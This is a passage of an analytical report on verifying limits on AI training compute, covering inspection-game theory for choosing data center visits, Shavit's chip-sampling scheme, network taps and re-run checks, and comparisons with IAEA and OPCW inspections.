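| 200 | 22.2% | 2.7% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 0.6% | 3 |

These gains and penalties are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Once the penalty is much larger than the gains, doubling it roughly halves the number of visits, but the savings shrink quickly. Raising the penalty from 10 to 200 saves 114 visits a year, and raising it from 200 to 1,000 saves only 11 more. If the penalty L is less than about 5.6, even yearly inspections wouldn't deter a large site from cheating, because one visit in ten would miss the violation.

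Setting visit probabilities by temptation requires far fewer visits than drawing all 300 sites with equal probability, which would take 67 visits to give the large sites their 22.2 percent. Drawing sites in proportion to their size comes close to the right probabilities when penalties are high. With L at 200, a large site offers ten times the gain of a small one and needs about eight times the visit probability. With L at 10, it needs only 2.5 times the probability, so a size-weighted draw would result in far too few visits to small sites.

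The table also suggests that an inspectorate could save money by catching very few violators and punishing them severely, but this works only up to a point. Becker shows that it would be the cheapest policy if offenders cared only about the average outcome, and notes that English-speaking countries tended toward it in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. However, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems out of proportion. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a fine of ten times its value deters it no more than a fine that bankrupts it.

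Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker works out that people who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the higher chance of conviction. The American crime statistics he cites indicate that offenders enjoy risk. If AI companies that break rules resemble them (evidence from other inspectorates comes later), three visits a year with enormous fines would deter less than 14 visits with large fines.

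These visit probabilities also have to hold over the period in which inspectors could see the violation. If chips have left a building for good, a visit at any later time of year can reveal it. A month-long training run that leaves no trace is visible only during that month. If such a run brought operators the same gains as removing chips, inspectors would need the same probabilities every month, or about 168 visits a year instead of 14.

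### Visits that the operator can count

An operator that sees inspectors come and go can also use their visits to decide when to cheat. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analyzed this problem for inspectors with a fixed number of inspections to use over a fixed series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

The simplest case has two periods and one visit. The operator can violate once, gaining 1 if undetected and losing 1 if caught. A visit in the same period always finds the violation, and the operator can see whether inspectors came in the first period. Let p be the probability that the visit is in the first period.

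If the operator violates in the first period, it gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, so its expected gain is 1 − 2p. If it waits, there is a probability p that the inspectors have already used their visit, and it can then violate safely and gain 1. Otherwise the visit is still to come, so it complies and gains nothing, which makes the expected gain from waiting p.

The inspectors want to make the operator's better option as poor as possible. Raising p makes an early violation less attractive and waiting more attractive, so they do best by making the two equal, which requires 1 − 2p = p. They should therefore visit in the first period with probability p = 1/3 and otherwise save the visit. The operator then expects to gain 1/3 whichever option it takes. If the inspectors tossed a coin instead, the operator could expect to gain 1/2 by waiting.

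A coin toss would be the right way to choose the period if the operator couldn't see the visit. Violating in either period would then be equally likely to succeed or fail, for an average payoff of zero. Being able to count visits raises the operator's average payoff by 1/3, and all of that gain comes from cases where it sees the inspectors leave and knows they can't return.

Von Stengel gives the general solution. Let n be the number of periods left, m the number of visits left, and r the penalty divided by the gain. With C(n, i) again standing for the number of ways to choose i items from n, define

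s(n, m) = r<sup>m</sup> + C(n, 1) × r<sup>m−1</sup> + C(n, 2) × r<sup>m−2</sup> + … + C(n, m)

The inspectors should visit in the current period with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

For two periods, one visit and r = 1, this is 1/(1 + 2), the same 1/3. For a site with three visits in 12 months and a penalty of four times the gain, as at the large sites above, the chance of a visit in January is 115/740, or 15.5 percent, compared with 25 percent if visits were spread evenly. The inspectors save visits for later because using them all by June would leave the site unguarded for the rest of the year. If they have only one visit for the year, the chance of using it should be 1/16 in each of the first 11 months and 5/16 in December.

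Inspectors usually don't know whether an operator has already cheated undetected or how many more violations it is planning, but the formula doesn't depend on either. It holds as long as the penalty for each violation is the same multiple of that violation's gain.

If the inspectorate commits to these probabilities, the operator complies as long as any visits remain and cheats as soon as they run out. With three visits in 12 months, the visits run out before the end of the year 22 percent of the time (165/740).

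Deciding whether to visit by a separate random draw each month removes the problem. If inspectors have a 25 percent chance of visiting the site every month, regardless of earlier visits, they still average three visits a year. But an operator that violates in any month has a 75 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 25 percent chance of losing 4, for an average loss of 0.25. This is true even in December, after the inspectors have already come five times. The chance of cheating falls from 22 percent to zero with the same average number of visits.

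The drawback is an uneven workload. Inspectors would visit this one site six or more times in about one year in 18, and not at all in about one year in 32. With many sites, the swings largely cancel out. For the 300 sites in the table, the inspectorate could hold a draw every working day, giving each large site about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a visit and each small one about 1 in 9,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that would match the visit probabilities for a penalty of 200. The inspectorate would make about 15 visits in an average year instead of 14, because some sites would be drawn twice. In roughly three years out of four, it would make between 11 and 19.

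The inspectorate therefore needs money for more visits than it expects to make. If it could afford only 15 and the operators knew, they would again count visits to work out how many were left. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection instead of a number of inspections, and use a public randomizing device.

Another remedy is to use checks that the operator can't count. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes on-site inspections, which the operator sees, from remote surveillance, which it may not see. An operator can't tell whether anyone looked at last month's footage from a sealed camera. If the inspectorate reviewed a random tenth of the footage, the operator would learn nothing from a month without contact.

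### When there are too few visits

The 14 visits in the table deter everyone, but an inspectorate might be able to make only ten. Researchers on airport and port protection have studied this kind of shortage using models called Stackelberg security games. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes a defender that has far fewer patrols than targets and sets the probability of covering each one. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks the target with the highest expected payoff, so the defender chooses the probabilities that leave it best off given that response.

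If the inspectorate had ten visits and one violator were choosing the best of the 300 sites, each large site would have a 21.1 percent chance of a visit and each small site a 1.4 percent chance. The violator would then expect a gain of 2.5 at every site, compared with 50 at a large site that inspectors never visited. Moving a visit from one group to the other would make the sites in the group that lost it more attractive to the violator.

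The same plan could fail badly against 300 separate operators. Each would face a chance of a visit slightly below its threshold and could expect to gain 2.5 by cheating, so all 300 might do it. The inspectorate would do better to keep the large sites at their full 22.2 percent, which takes 6.7 visits, and use the other 3.3 to bring 123 of the small sites up to 2.7 percent. The remaining 147 small sites would get no visits. Spreading a shortage of visits evenly can therefore be the worst choice, although this result depends on operators calculating more exactly than most companies probably do.

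*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds a related rule for two inspected parties. Inspectors should put all their effort into one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, and divide it between them if each adds less. Both cases apply to data center visits. An inspector who gets only as far as the gate detects nothing, so effort adds more once the inspector is inside. After that, the 300th serial number adds much less than the first. The rule therefore supports the short visits recommended earlier, as long as inspectors get past the gate each time.

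Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a security game since 2007 to place checkpoints and dog patrols. They seized more guns and drugs afterwards, according to Perrault and colleagues, but attacks on airports are so rare that it is hard to tell how well such a system works. Fare evasion is a better test because it is common.

The Los Angeles Metro had no ticket barriers, and officers could check only a small share of its roughly 300,000 daily riders. The first computer-made schedules listed which trains each team should board and when. In four of five trials, something interrupted the schedule. An officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train on the list, and the rest of the schedule was useless. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty and a Case Study*, replaced the fixed schedule with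 a plan on the officer's phone that gave a next step from wherever the officer was.

A 21-day field trial compared game-theoretic schedules with schedules drawn simply at random, which officers could improve using what they knew about conditions that day. The game-theoretic schedules caught significantly more fare evaders. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls this the largest field evaluation of security games by length and number of officers.

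The experiment measured how many evaders the officers caught, not whether they deterred evasion. Its lesson about interruptions applies more directly to data centers, where inspectors will miss flights, fall ill and argue with guards about access. If the inspectorate always dropped a visit after a delay, an operator with something to hide would have a reason to cause delays. The plan needs a rule for handling delays that leaves the site at least as likely to be visited as it was before.

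### One state with many sites

A state that controls all 300 sites sees every visit, so it knows much better than a company with one data center how much of the inspectorate's budget is left. It can also cheat at several sites at once.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines what a defender should do when it doesn't know whether the attacker has observed its strategy. When the attacker can strike only one target and the defender can assign its patrols flexibly, this uncertainty hardly matters, because the best strategy against an attacker that has observed it is also a best response to one that hasn't. When the attacker can strike several targets, this is often untrue, and the defender may need different strategies for the two cases. An inspectorate that publishes its inspection probabilities avoids this problem because it knows the state has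 seen them.

An inspectorate that publishes its probabilities still has to choose them. The thresholds for the 300 sites assume that violations at different sites are unconnected. Suppose a state can link ten small sites for a forbidden training run worth 200, although each site would be worth only 5 by itself. With a detection probability of 2.4 percent at each site, inspectors have a 78 percent chance of finding nothing at any of the ten. If the state loses 200 when they find something, it can expect to gain about 112.

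To deter the joint run, the inspectorate needs a 50 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten sites. This requires a 6.7 percent chance of detection at each site, which means increasing visits to the small sites from 7 to about 20 a year. Total visits, including those to the large sites, rise from 14 to 27 a year.

Deterrence also depends heavily on whether penalties continue after the first discovery. Suppose a state cheats at all 30 large sites, each with a detection probability of 20 percent. Inspectors are almost certain to find at least one violation, and on average they find six. If the state pays 200 for each of the six, it loses 1,200 and breaks even, because it gains 1,200 from the 24 sites they missed. If it pays 200 only once, it comes out 1,000 ahead, so the same published probabilities don't deter it.

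If the first discovery instead leads inspectors to search every other site, and the state has to give up whatever it gained, cheating at all 30 will almost certainly result in a loss of 200. Von Stengel's game similarly ends when the inspectors catch a violation, on the grounds that a known violator would then come under much tighter surveillance. This assumption is demanding for a small inspectorate, since a staff sized for 14 visits a year would suddenly have to visit 300 sites. The inspectorate would need an agreement to borrow inspectors from elsewhere, and the state would have to believe that they would come.

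### Guessing what operators want

All of these calculations use numbers that the inspectorate doesn't have. It can measure its own detection rates, but only the operator knows, if anyone does, how much it would gain from a violation. According to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, an inspectorate can plan for the fastest detection using only technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but to plan for deterrence it must also estimate what each side wants.

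Slightly underestimating the gain from cheating can remove deterrence. Suppose the inspectorate sets its visits for a gain of 50 at the large sites and the true figure is 55. Cheating would then bring an average profit of 4, and all 30 operators would have a reason to try it. Overestimating the gain adds only a few visits. If the inspectorate assumed that every gain was 50 percent higher than its best guess, it would make about 20 visits a year instead of 14, which seems a reasonable way to guard against error.

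Real operators won't all start cheating at the same point. Some overestimate their chances of getting away with it, and others wouldn't cheat for any sum. The US Coast Guard's patrol-planning system, PROTECT, allows for some of this variation. Risk analysts first assigned a value to each target in the port of Boston, based on the economic damage and loss of life that an attack would cause (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). The system then uses a model called quantal response, in which attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In simulations, this coped better with errors in the estimates than a model with a perfectly rational attacker. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that models of imperfect attackers also did better in experiments with human players, both novices and security experts.

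PROTECT has scheduled patrols in Boston since April 2011. The U.S. Coast Guard says PROTECT eliminated the patterns in the old schedules and sent more patrols to the most valuable sites. A data center inspectorate could do the equivalent by letting visit probabilities rise smoothly with the estimated gain and leaving no site at zero. That would also soften the split between the 123 small sites that are protected and the 147 that are abandoned, because an operator slightly below its threshold would be only somewhat more likely to cheat than one slightly above it.

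The penalty is uncertain too. L is the loss that an operator expects, which may be much smaller than the maximum fine in the statute. Becker's probability is the chance of conviction, and a company with good lawyers may try to negotiate after inspectors discover a violation. If half of the violations that inspectors found went unpunished and the operators kept their gains, the effect would be the same as halving the visit detection rate. The inspectorate would need 28 visits a year instead of 14 to make up for the weak prosecution.

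## How many chip checks would catch a forbidden training run?

A missing chip leaves an empty slot that an inspector can see, but a forbidden training run leaves every chip in its place. To find such a run by sampling, inspectors need evidence on each chip of what it has been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to create that evidence and calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

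### Fingerprints of a model

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of it. The piece consists of millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts at every step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software would interrupt the work about once every ten days, at random moments so that the operator couldn't load weights from a permitted model just beforehand. Each time, it would save a copy of the weights in the operator's storage and compute a hash, a short code that identifies them. The same weights always give the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The chip would keep the hash for the inspectors or send it to a server they trust.

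Inspectors would draw chips at random from the list. For each chip, they would confirm the serial number, read the hashes and check the logging for signs of tampering. They could do this at the data center, or the operator could remove the server and ship it to a neutral site, which may suit operators that don't want inspectors in the building.

The operator then has to account for each hash with a record of the training run it came from. The record contains the training data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved along the way. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would choose a few pairs of consecutive copies and repeat only the steps between them. If training from the first copy produces something very close to the second, that part of the record passes. The re-run would take place on chips that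 both sides trust, so that inspectors learn the result without seeing the operator's data. Operators would have to keep records of small runs too, because without a record nobody can tell whether a hash came from a small run or a large one.

One hash from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the inspectorate needs to sample only one of the chips that took part.

### Shavit's formula

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors have to check in each round:

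s ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e<sup>−f × T<sub>m</sub></sup>)) × T<sub>m</sub> / T

The last column of the table shows the values behind Shavit's staffing estimate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Desired chance of catching the run (Shavit writes p) | 90% |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
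| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| T<sub>m</sub> | Days between rounds of checks | 30 |
| C | Chips on the list | 10 million |
| f | Average number of hashes a chip logs per day | 0.1 |
| s | Chips to check in each round | about 19,000 |

Dividing H by a and T gives the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, here about 1,270. Dividing that by C gives the chance that a random draw picks one of them, about 1 in 7,900. The chip may not have logged anything during the run, but the chance that it logged at least one hash in 30 days is 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95 percent. A single check therefore has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of exposing the run. As with serial numbers, the chance that every check misses falls as checks are added, reaching 10 percent after about 19,000. The factor T<sub>m</sub>/T accounts for longer runs. A run that lasts three rounds is subject to three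 draws, so each draw can be a third of the size.

A hash from the first H FLOP of a run does not show that the run went past H, because the operator could have stopped there. The formula therefore guarantees a 90 percent chance of detection only for runs that reach twice H. To catch runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with that probability, an inspectorate has to set H to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which doubles the number of checks.

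An operator gains very little by using fewer chips for longer. Suppose a run occupies 20 percent of all chips for a month and inspectors would catch it 90 percent of the time. If the operator spread the run over 100 months on 0.2 percent of the chips, inspectors would still catch it 87 percent of the time, because the chips would face 100 rounds of checks. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

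### From 232 inspectors to three

Checking 19,000 chips a month comes to about 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, or four each working day, which gives about 232 inspectors for the whole world. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate, made in 2023, is for a time several years ahead, with more than five times the 2022 stock of chips and each chip three times as fast as an H100.

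Shavit also calculates the yearly number of checks for operators of different sizes. These figures are for H100s and a run spread over a year, with a round of checks every 30 days. The last two rows are projections for larger models, with one trillion and ten trillion weights, trained in the same way as Chinchilla.

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Operator with 1,000 chips | Operator with 100,000 chips | Operator with 10 million chips |
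|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla, 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

The number of checks depends on the share of all the chips' capacity that the run uses. If the run uses 1 percent of the capacity for a month, inspectors need about 240 checks that month, and if it uses 0.1 percent, they need about 2,400. Each column of the table has 100 times as many chips as the column to its left, and needs about 100 times as many checks. Moving down the table, the number of checks falls roughly in proportion as the runs get larger.

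The last column applies to an international rule, because several operators could each contribute a few chips to one run, and a government might order its companies to do so. Shavit proposes treating all operators as one and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips.

Shavit's 10 million fast chips would equal 30 million H100s. The actual stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and is roughly 50 million now, if quarterly additions have kept doubling every nine months. The formula can use H100-equivalents instead of chips because only capacity matters, as long as faster chips are proportionally more likely to be selected.

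The size of today's largest runs is harder to estimate because leading developers rarely publish it. A figure of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 50 times Shavit's, is probably low. Colossus 2 could finish a run of that size in about five days at 40 percent of its 8-bit speed, and one ten times larger in seven weeks. The table uses Shavit's other assumptions, with each H100 performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second.

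| World stock in H100-equivalents | Run in FLOP | Share of capacity for a month | Checks a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit) | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.013% | 232,000 | 232 |
| 20 million | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.019% | 154,000 | 154 |
| 50 million | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.008% | 386,000 | 386 |
| 20 million | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.0% | 3,000 | 3 |
| 50 million | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.4% | 7,600 | 8 |
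| 50 million | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.9% | 750 | 1 |

A fixed threshold therefore takes more checks to enforce every year. If the rule forbids runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the world's chip capacity doubles, a run of that size uses half as large a share of the chips, and inspectors need twice as many checks to catch it. If the rule is meant to limit what models can do, better algorithms add to the problem, because developers can reach the same ability with a smaller run. A rule against frontier runs takes far fewer checks to enforce, because those runs grow along with the world's stock of chips.

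Three inspectors could read 3,000 chips a year, but they probably couldn't travel to all of them, because a worldwide draw of 250 chips a month would spread the checks over many sites. Suppose that in the earlier example of 300 sites, the 30 large ones hold 80 percent of the capacity. About 200 of each month's checks would then fall on the large sites, reaching nearly all of them, and the other 50 would fall on about 46 of the small ones. The inspectors would have to visit around 75 sites a month, or 900 a year. Shipping the servers to a neutral site seems better, although operators would lose the use of some 3,000 working servers a year while inspectors examined them.

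### What the estimate depends on

Nobody has deployed the logging. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in use might lack the necessary security features and be impossible to upgrade, and the number of older chips has since grown into the millions. The chip's software would also have to recognize where the weights are in memory and whether the chip is training a model, since the same hardware can run climate simulations. Until engineers solve these problems, some chips would need exemptions, and finding no violations in a sample would be evidence only about the chips that aren't exempt.

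The records are also a weak point. Inspectors need a test that a false record can't pass, even if the operator uses more computing for the forgery than for the original run. Researchers have proposed tests that catch many forgeries, but they haven't proved that any test catches them all. The operator has to hand over its record before knowing which tests the inspectors will use, which may discourage some forgery attempts.

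The formula also assumes that C is right, meaning that no chips are missing from the list.

Shavit's scheme is designed to detect big training runs, on the assumption that they produce the most capable and dangerous models. The largest change since 2023 is that developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are the same kind of work as answering customers, so a limit on training has to specify whether they count. Records of reinforcement learning are also harder to check. One protection against forgery is for the operator to commit to its training data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates some of that data during the run.

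Inference, the work of running a finished model, also matters more. An operator can get better results from a model by letting it work longer or by running more copies, and a limit on training doesn't restrict either. If an operator completes a forbidden run, it can copy the model to other machines without leaving a trace. Shavit treats this copying as a separate problem.

Spreading a training run over many sites does less harm to the scheme, because a random worldwide sample of chips works equally well whether the run occupies one building or twenty. The practical difficulty is that many of those buildings may be small sites that inspectors seldom visit.

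### Recording traffic instead of chips

More recent designs use a device called a network tap to record the data passing through the cables around the AI chips. They don't change the chips, so they could work with ones already in use. On an optical cable, the first part of the tap can be as simple as two fused glass fibers that send some of the light down a second path.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps would hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the inspectorate. The operator would keep the original data and receive a copy of whatever the taps send, so it could confirm that they aren't leaking its secrets.

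Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word in a chatbot's answer. One customer's answer takes 120 packets and the next takes 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If inspectors later pick that hash at random, the operator has to send both prompts and both answers to a sealed checking facility. Computers there rerun the model on both prompts, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the new hash matches the old one, the operator has shown that this traffic came from the work it declared.

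This tests declared work, so it reveals hidden work only indirectly, by giving inspectors more reason to trust the operator's compute accounting. The operator would also have to send a hidden job's results out through a tapped cable and explain that traffic if inspectors selected it for inspection.

Taps at the edge of the building capture little of the data from a training run in progress, because the chips exchange most of it with one another. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* therefore also considers taps inside the data center.

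| Place of the tap | What passes through | Cost as a share of the data center | How much the tap could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside | Prompts, answers, commands, files | about 0.01% | Everything |
| Links to storage | Training data and saved models | 0.3–0.5% | Probably everything, as hashes |
| Links between groups of chips | Intermediate results of training | 0.2–1.5% | A random sample |

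The first figure is for about $885,000 of equipment at a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, and it allows for 100 times the expected traffic. Traffic is far heavier inside the building, where a single tap at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to record only samples. Even the samples may miss some traffic, because chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires, whose signals are harder to split than light. Cankaya expects that copper taps would take at least a year to reach production and would need the cooperation of equipment makers.

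Keeping the original data is cheap. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and assume each token is stored inefficiently, using 200 bytes. The operator would have to store about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, enough to fill 45,000 large hard drives. The drives would cost about €22.5 million in total, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site. Sensible compression would greatly reduce the storage needed.

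### Re-running a sample of the work

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would check training by re-running the steps between saved copies of the model, as in Shavit's scheme, and check inference by re-running a random sample of prompts. They could treat a simulation that saves its progress like training, and could test a program that screens many drug designs by re-running it on a few of them.

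A successful re-run shows that the declared work gives the declared result. Inspectors also need to know that the operator did the work, rather than inventing a record that happens to reproduce. Baker and colleagues collect further tests for this, including one based on a model's tendency to perform unusually well on the data it has just trained on. Inspectors can check whether each saved copy performs this way on the data that the record lists last for it. Training on the data in a random order also makes forgery harder. These tests have had only limited trials, and the random order doesn't work when the model produces its own training data.

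As with missing chips, the number of re-runs needed depends on the smallest share of bad work the inspectorate wants to catch, not on the total amount of work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example with 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an operator prove it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. For a fairly small model, 100 chips could produce proofs for about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeds, the inspectorate can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules.

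Of 17 billion requests a day, 0.028 percent is nearly 5 million. A sample of this size would expose a large forbidden service, but it would almost certainly miss dangerous requests if there were only a few. The method also takes a lot of computing for large models. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much computing for each proof.

Most of the parts for these systems exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 devices to tap, time-stamp and record its trading traffic, under rules that require records good enough for legal audits. But the complete system is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months, and in a study of taps, Cankaya calls for a working prototype as the most convincing evidence. The central analysis must confirm from the traffic between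 chips that a cluster ran only the declared work, and Baker and colleagues described it as unsolved in 2025.

A tapped data center would still need inspectors to make sure that no data leave by another route, that the cables run where the plans show, and that nobody has replaced a part. Cankaya's draft calls for continuous monitoring of the building and occasional inspection of randomly chosen components. Tapping would help a small inspectorate because computers would check the data center's work, so inspectors would no longer have to read hundreds of chips during a visit.

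### When a mismatch is an accident

A re-run that doesn't match the record may mean that the operator lied, but a software bug or a faulty chip may also have caused the mismatch. Under Cankaya's draft, the operator fails the check if it can't produce the data behind a hash, or if it produces data that give a different hash. If the data are authentic but the re-run gives a different result, inspectors have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the computers doing the re-run disagree with one another, and in that case the facility releases no result.

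Honest re-runs can differ because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which can occasionally change a word in an answer and everything after it. The remedy is to record whatever affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handled together. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce one small model's results exactly. For training, inspectors would probably have to accept small differences, and Baker and colleagues point to experiments in which the random variation was much smaller than the signs of cheating.

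Hardware fails too. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from the training of Meta's Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which comes to 96 a day at a site with 200,000 chips. Most of these failures interrupt the work, so the operator knows about them. Errors that silently change a result are rarer. Studies cited by Baker and colleagues found maximum rates of one and 30 memory errors per billion hours, which would mean one error every seven months or one a week at the same site.

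Even a low rate of innocent mismatches makes sampling much less powerful. Suppose a cheating operator has falsified 0.1 percent of its records. If re-runs of genuine records never failed, 3,000 re-runs would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting the cheating. If one in 1,000 failed, inspectors would expect three mismatches in 3,000 re-runs from an honest operator and six from the cheating operator. Raising the alarm at eight mismatches would mean accusing an honest operator about 1 percent of the time but catching the cheating operator only 26 percent of the time. With 30,000 re-runs, inspectors would expect 30 mismatches from the honest operator and 60 from the cheating one. An alarm at 45 would then catch the cheating operator about 98 percent of the time, with fewer than 1 percent false alarms.

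It is therefore worth reducing innocent mismatches before increasing the sample. The simplest step is to repeat the re-run, since a random hardware error probably won't occur twice. A false record will fail every time, but so will a record with an honest mistake, so repetition can't settle every case.

Cankaya's draft recommends testing the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps by which the operator reveals more and more until the cause is clear. Without these agreed steps, a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, which would lower the detection probability that matters for deterrence. If the inspectorate instead treated every bug as a violation, the agreement it enforces would soon collapse. The draft cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

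The investigations also need staff. If 30,000 re-runs produced 30 mismatches a year and each took two engineers a week to investigate, the work would take 60 person-weeks, more than one person's full year, even if every operator was honest.

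## How do nuclear and chemical inspectors cover many sites?

For decades, arms-control inspectors have made far fewer visits than they would need to check everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) picks a small number of ordinary chemical plants each year from a list of thousands. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026.

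| Inspectorate | What it covers | Visits a year | How it picks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | More than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations | About 3,000 | A schedule that depends on the material, plus random visits |
| OPCW, ordinary chemical plants | More than 4,500 sites | 130 | Weighted random draw |
| New START, each side | Up to 800 launchers and bombers | 18, until 2020 | Inspectors' choice, announced after they arrive |

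### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA starts from roughly how much nuclear material is needed to make a bomb, which it calls a significant quantity. Baker lists 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors want to notice a diversion within that time, so they check material with a short conversion time more often. The interval between checks is one, three or twelve months. It is one month for highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2026) noted in a report on Iran, and a year for low-enriched uranium because a state would first have to enrich it further. Critics say modern centrifuges have made the one-year interval too long.

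Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A diverter would need ten of them for a significant quantity. By the sample-size formula given earlier, inspectors have to check 42 containers every month for a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for 90 to 95 percent with its most sensitive material. Critics argue that a bomb may need only a half to an eighth of what the agency assumes. Inspectors would have to check 74 containers if a half is enough, since a diverter would then need only five, and 137 if an eighth is enough, since a diverter would need only two.

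A data center inspectorate could set its deadlines for detecting missing chips by how long those chips would need to finish a forbidden training run. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two weeks and 10<sup>26</sup> in nearly five months. Unlike the conversion time for uranium, which depends mostly on chemistry and metalworking, this time shrinks as more chips go missing, so 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two weeks. The operator would first have to install the chips somewhere with enough power and cooling, which would probably give inspectors a few more months. Even so, an inspectorate that visited each site once a year could easily discover the loss only after the run was over.

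### What 3,000 visits a year can do

The IAEA reported more than 3,000 field verifications in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It carried out nearly 3,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors also collected nearly 1,000 samples that year, and the agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

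The agency visits each location a little over twice a year on average. With the 280 inspectors it had in 2021, that comes to about 11 visits per inspector per year. The number is low because some visits take a lot of work. Most facilities have a full inventory once a year, which at a large plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks. The agency's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, or roughly $50,000 per visit, including the supporting laboratories and analysts. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, quotes the head of the safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, as calling the present situation the most financially strained so far.

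An AI chip inspectorate of the same size, making 3,000 visits a year, could visit each of the 300 data centers in the earlier example ten times annually. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, not counting the seals. By comparison, if the world had 50 million chips and a violation required 10,000 of them for a year, a chip inspectorate would need about 11,500 chip checks a year for a 90 percent chance of detection, according to a formula close to Shavit's. If each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, as Baker assumes, operators would lose about 0.006 percent of their computing time. These rough figures suggest that access and trustworthy evidence would be harder to get than enough inspectors.

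The IAEA's record at declared sites is good. Baker found no known case in which a state diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead, so the record may be good partly because that route was easier.

### Arriving before the operator is ready

An operator that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. The IAEA therefore adds randomly timed visits to its regular schedule. It usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of these visits, but it also has an arrangement for a limited number of unannounced visits to enrichment plants.

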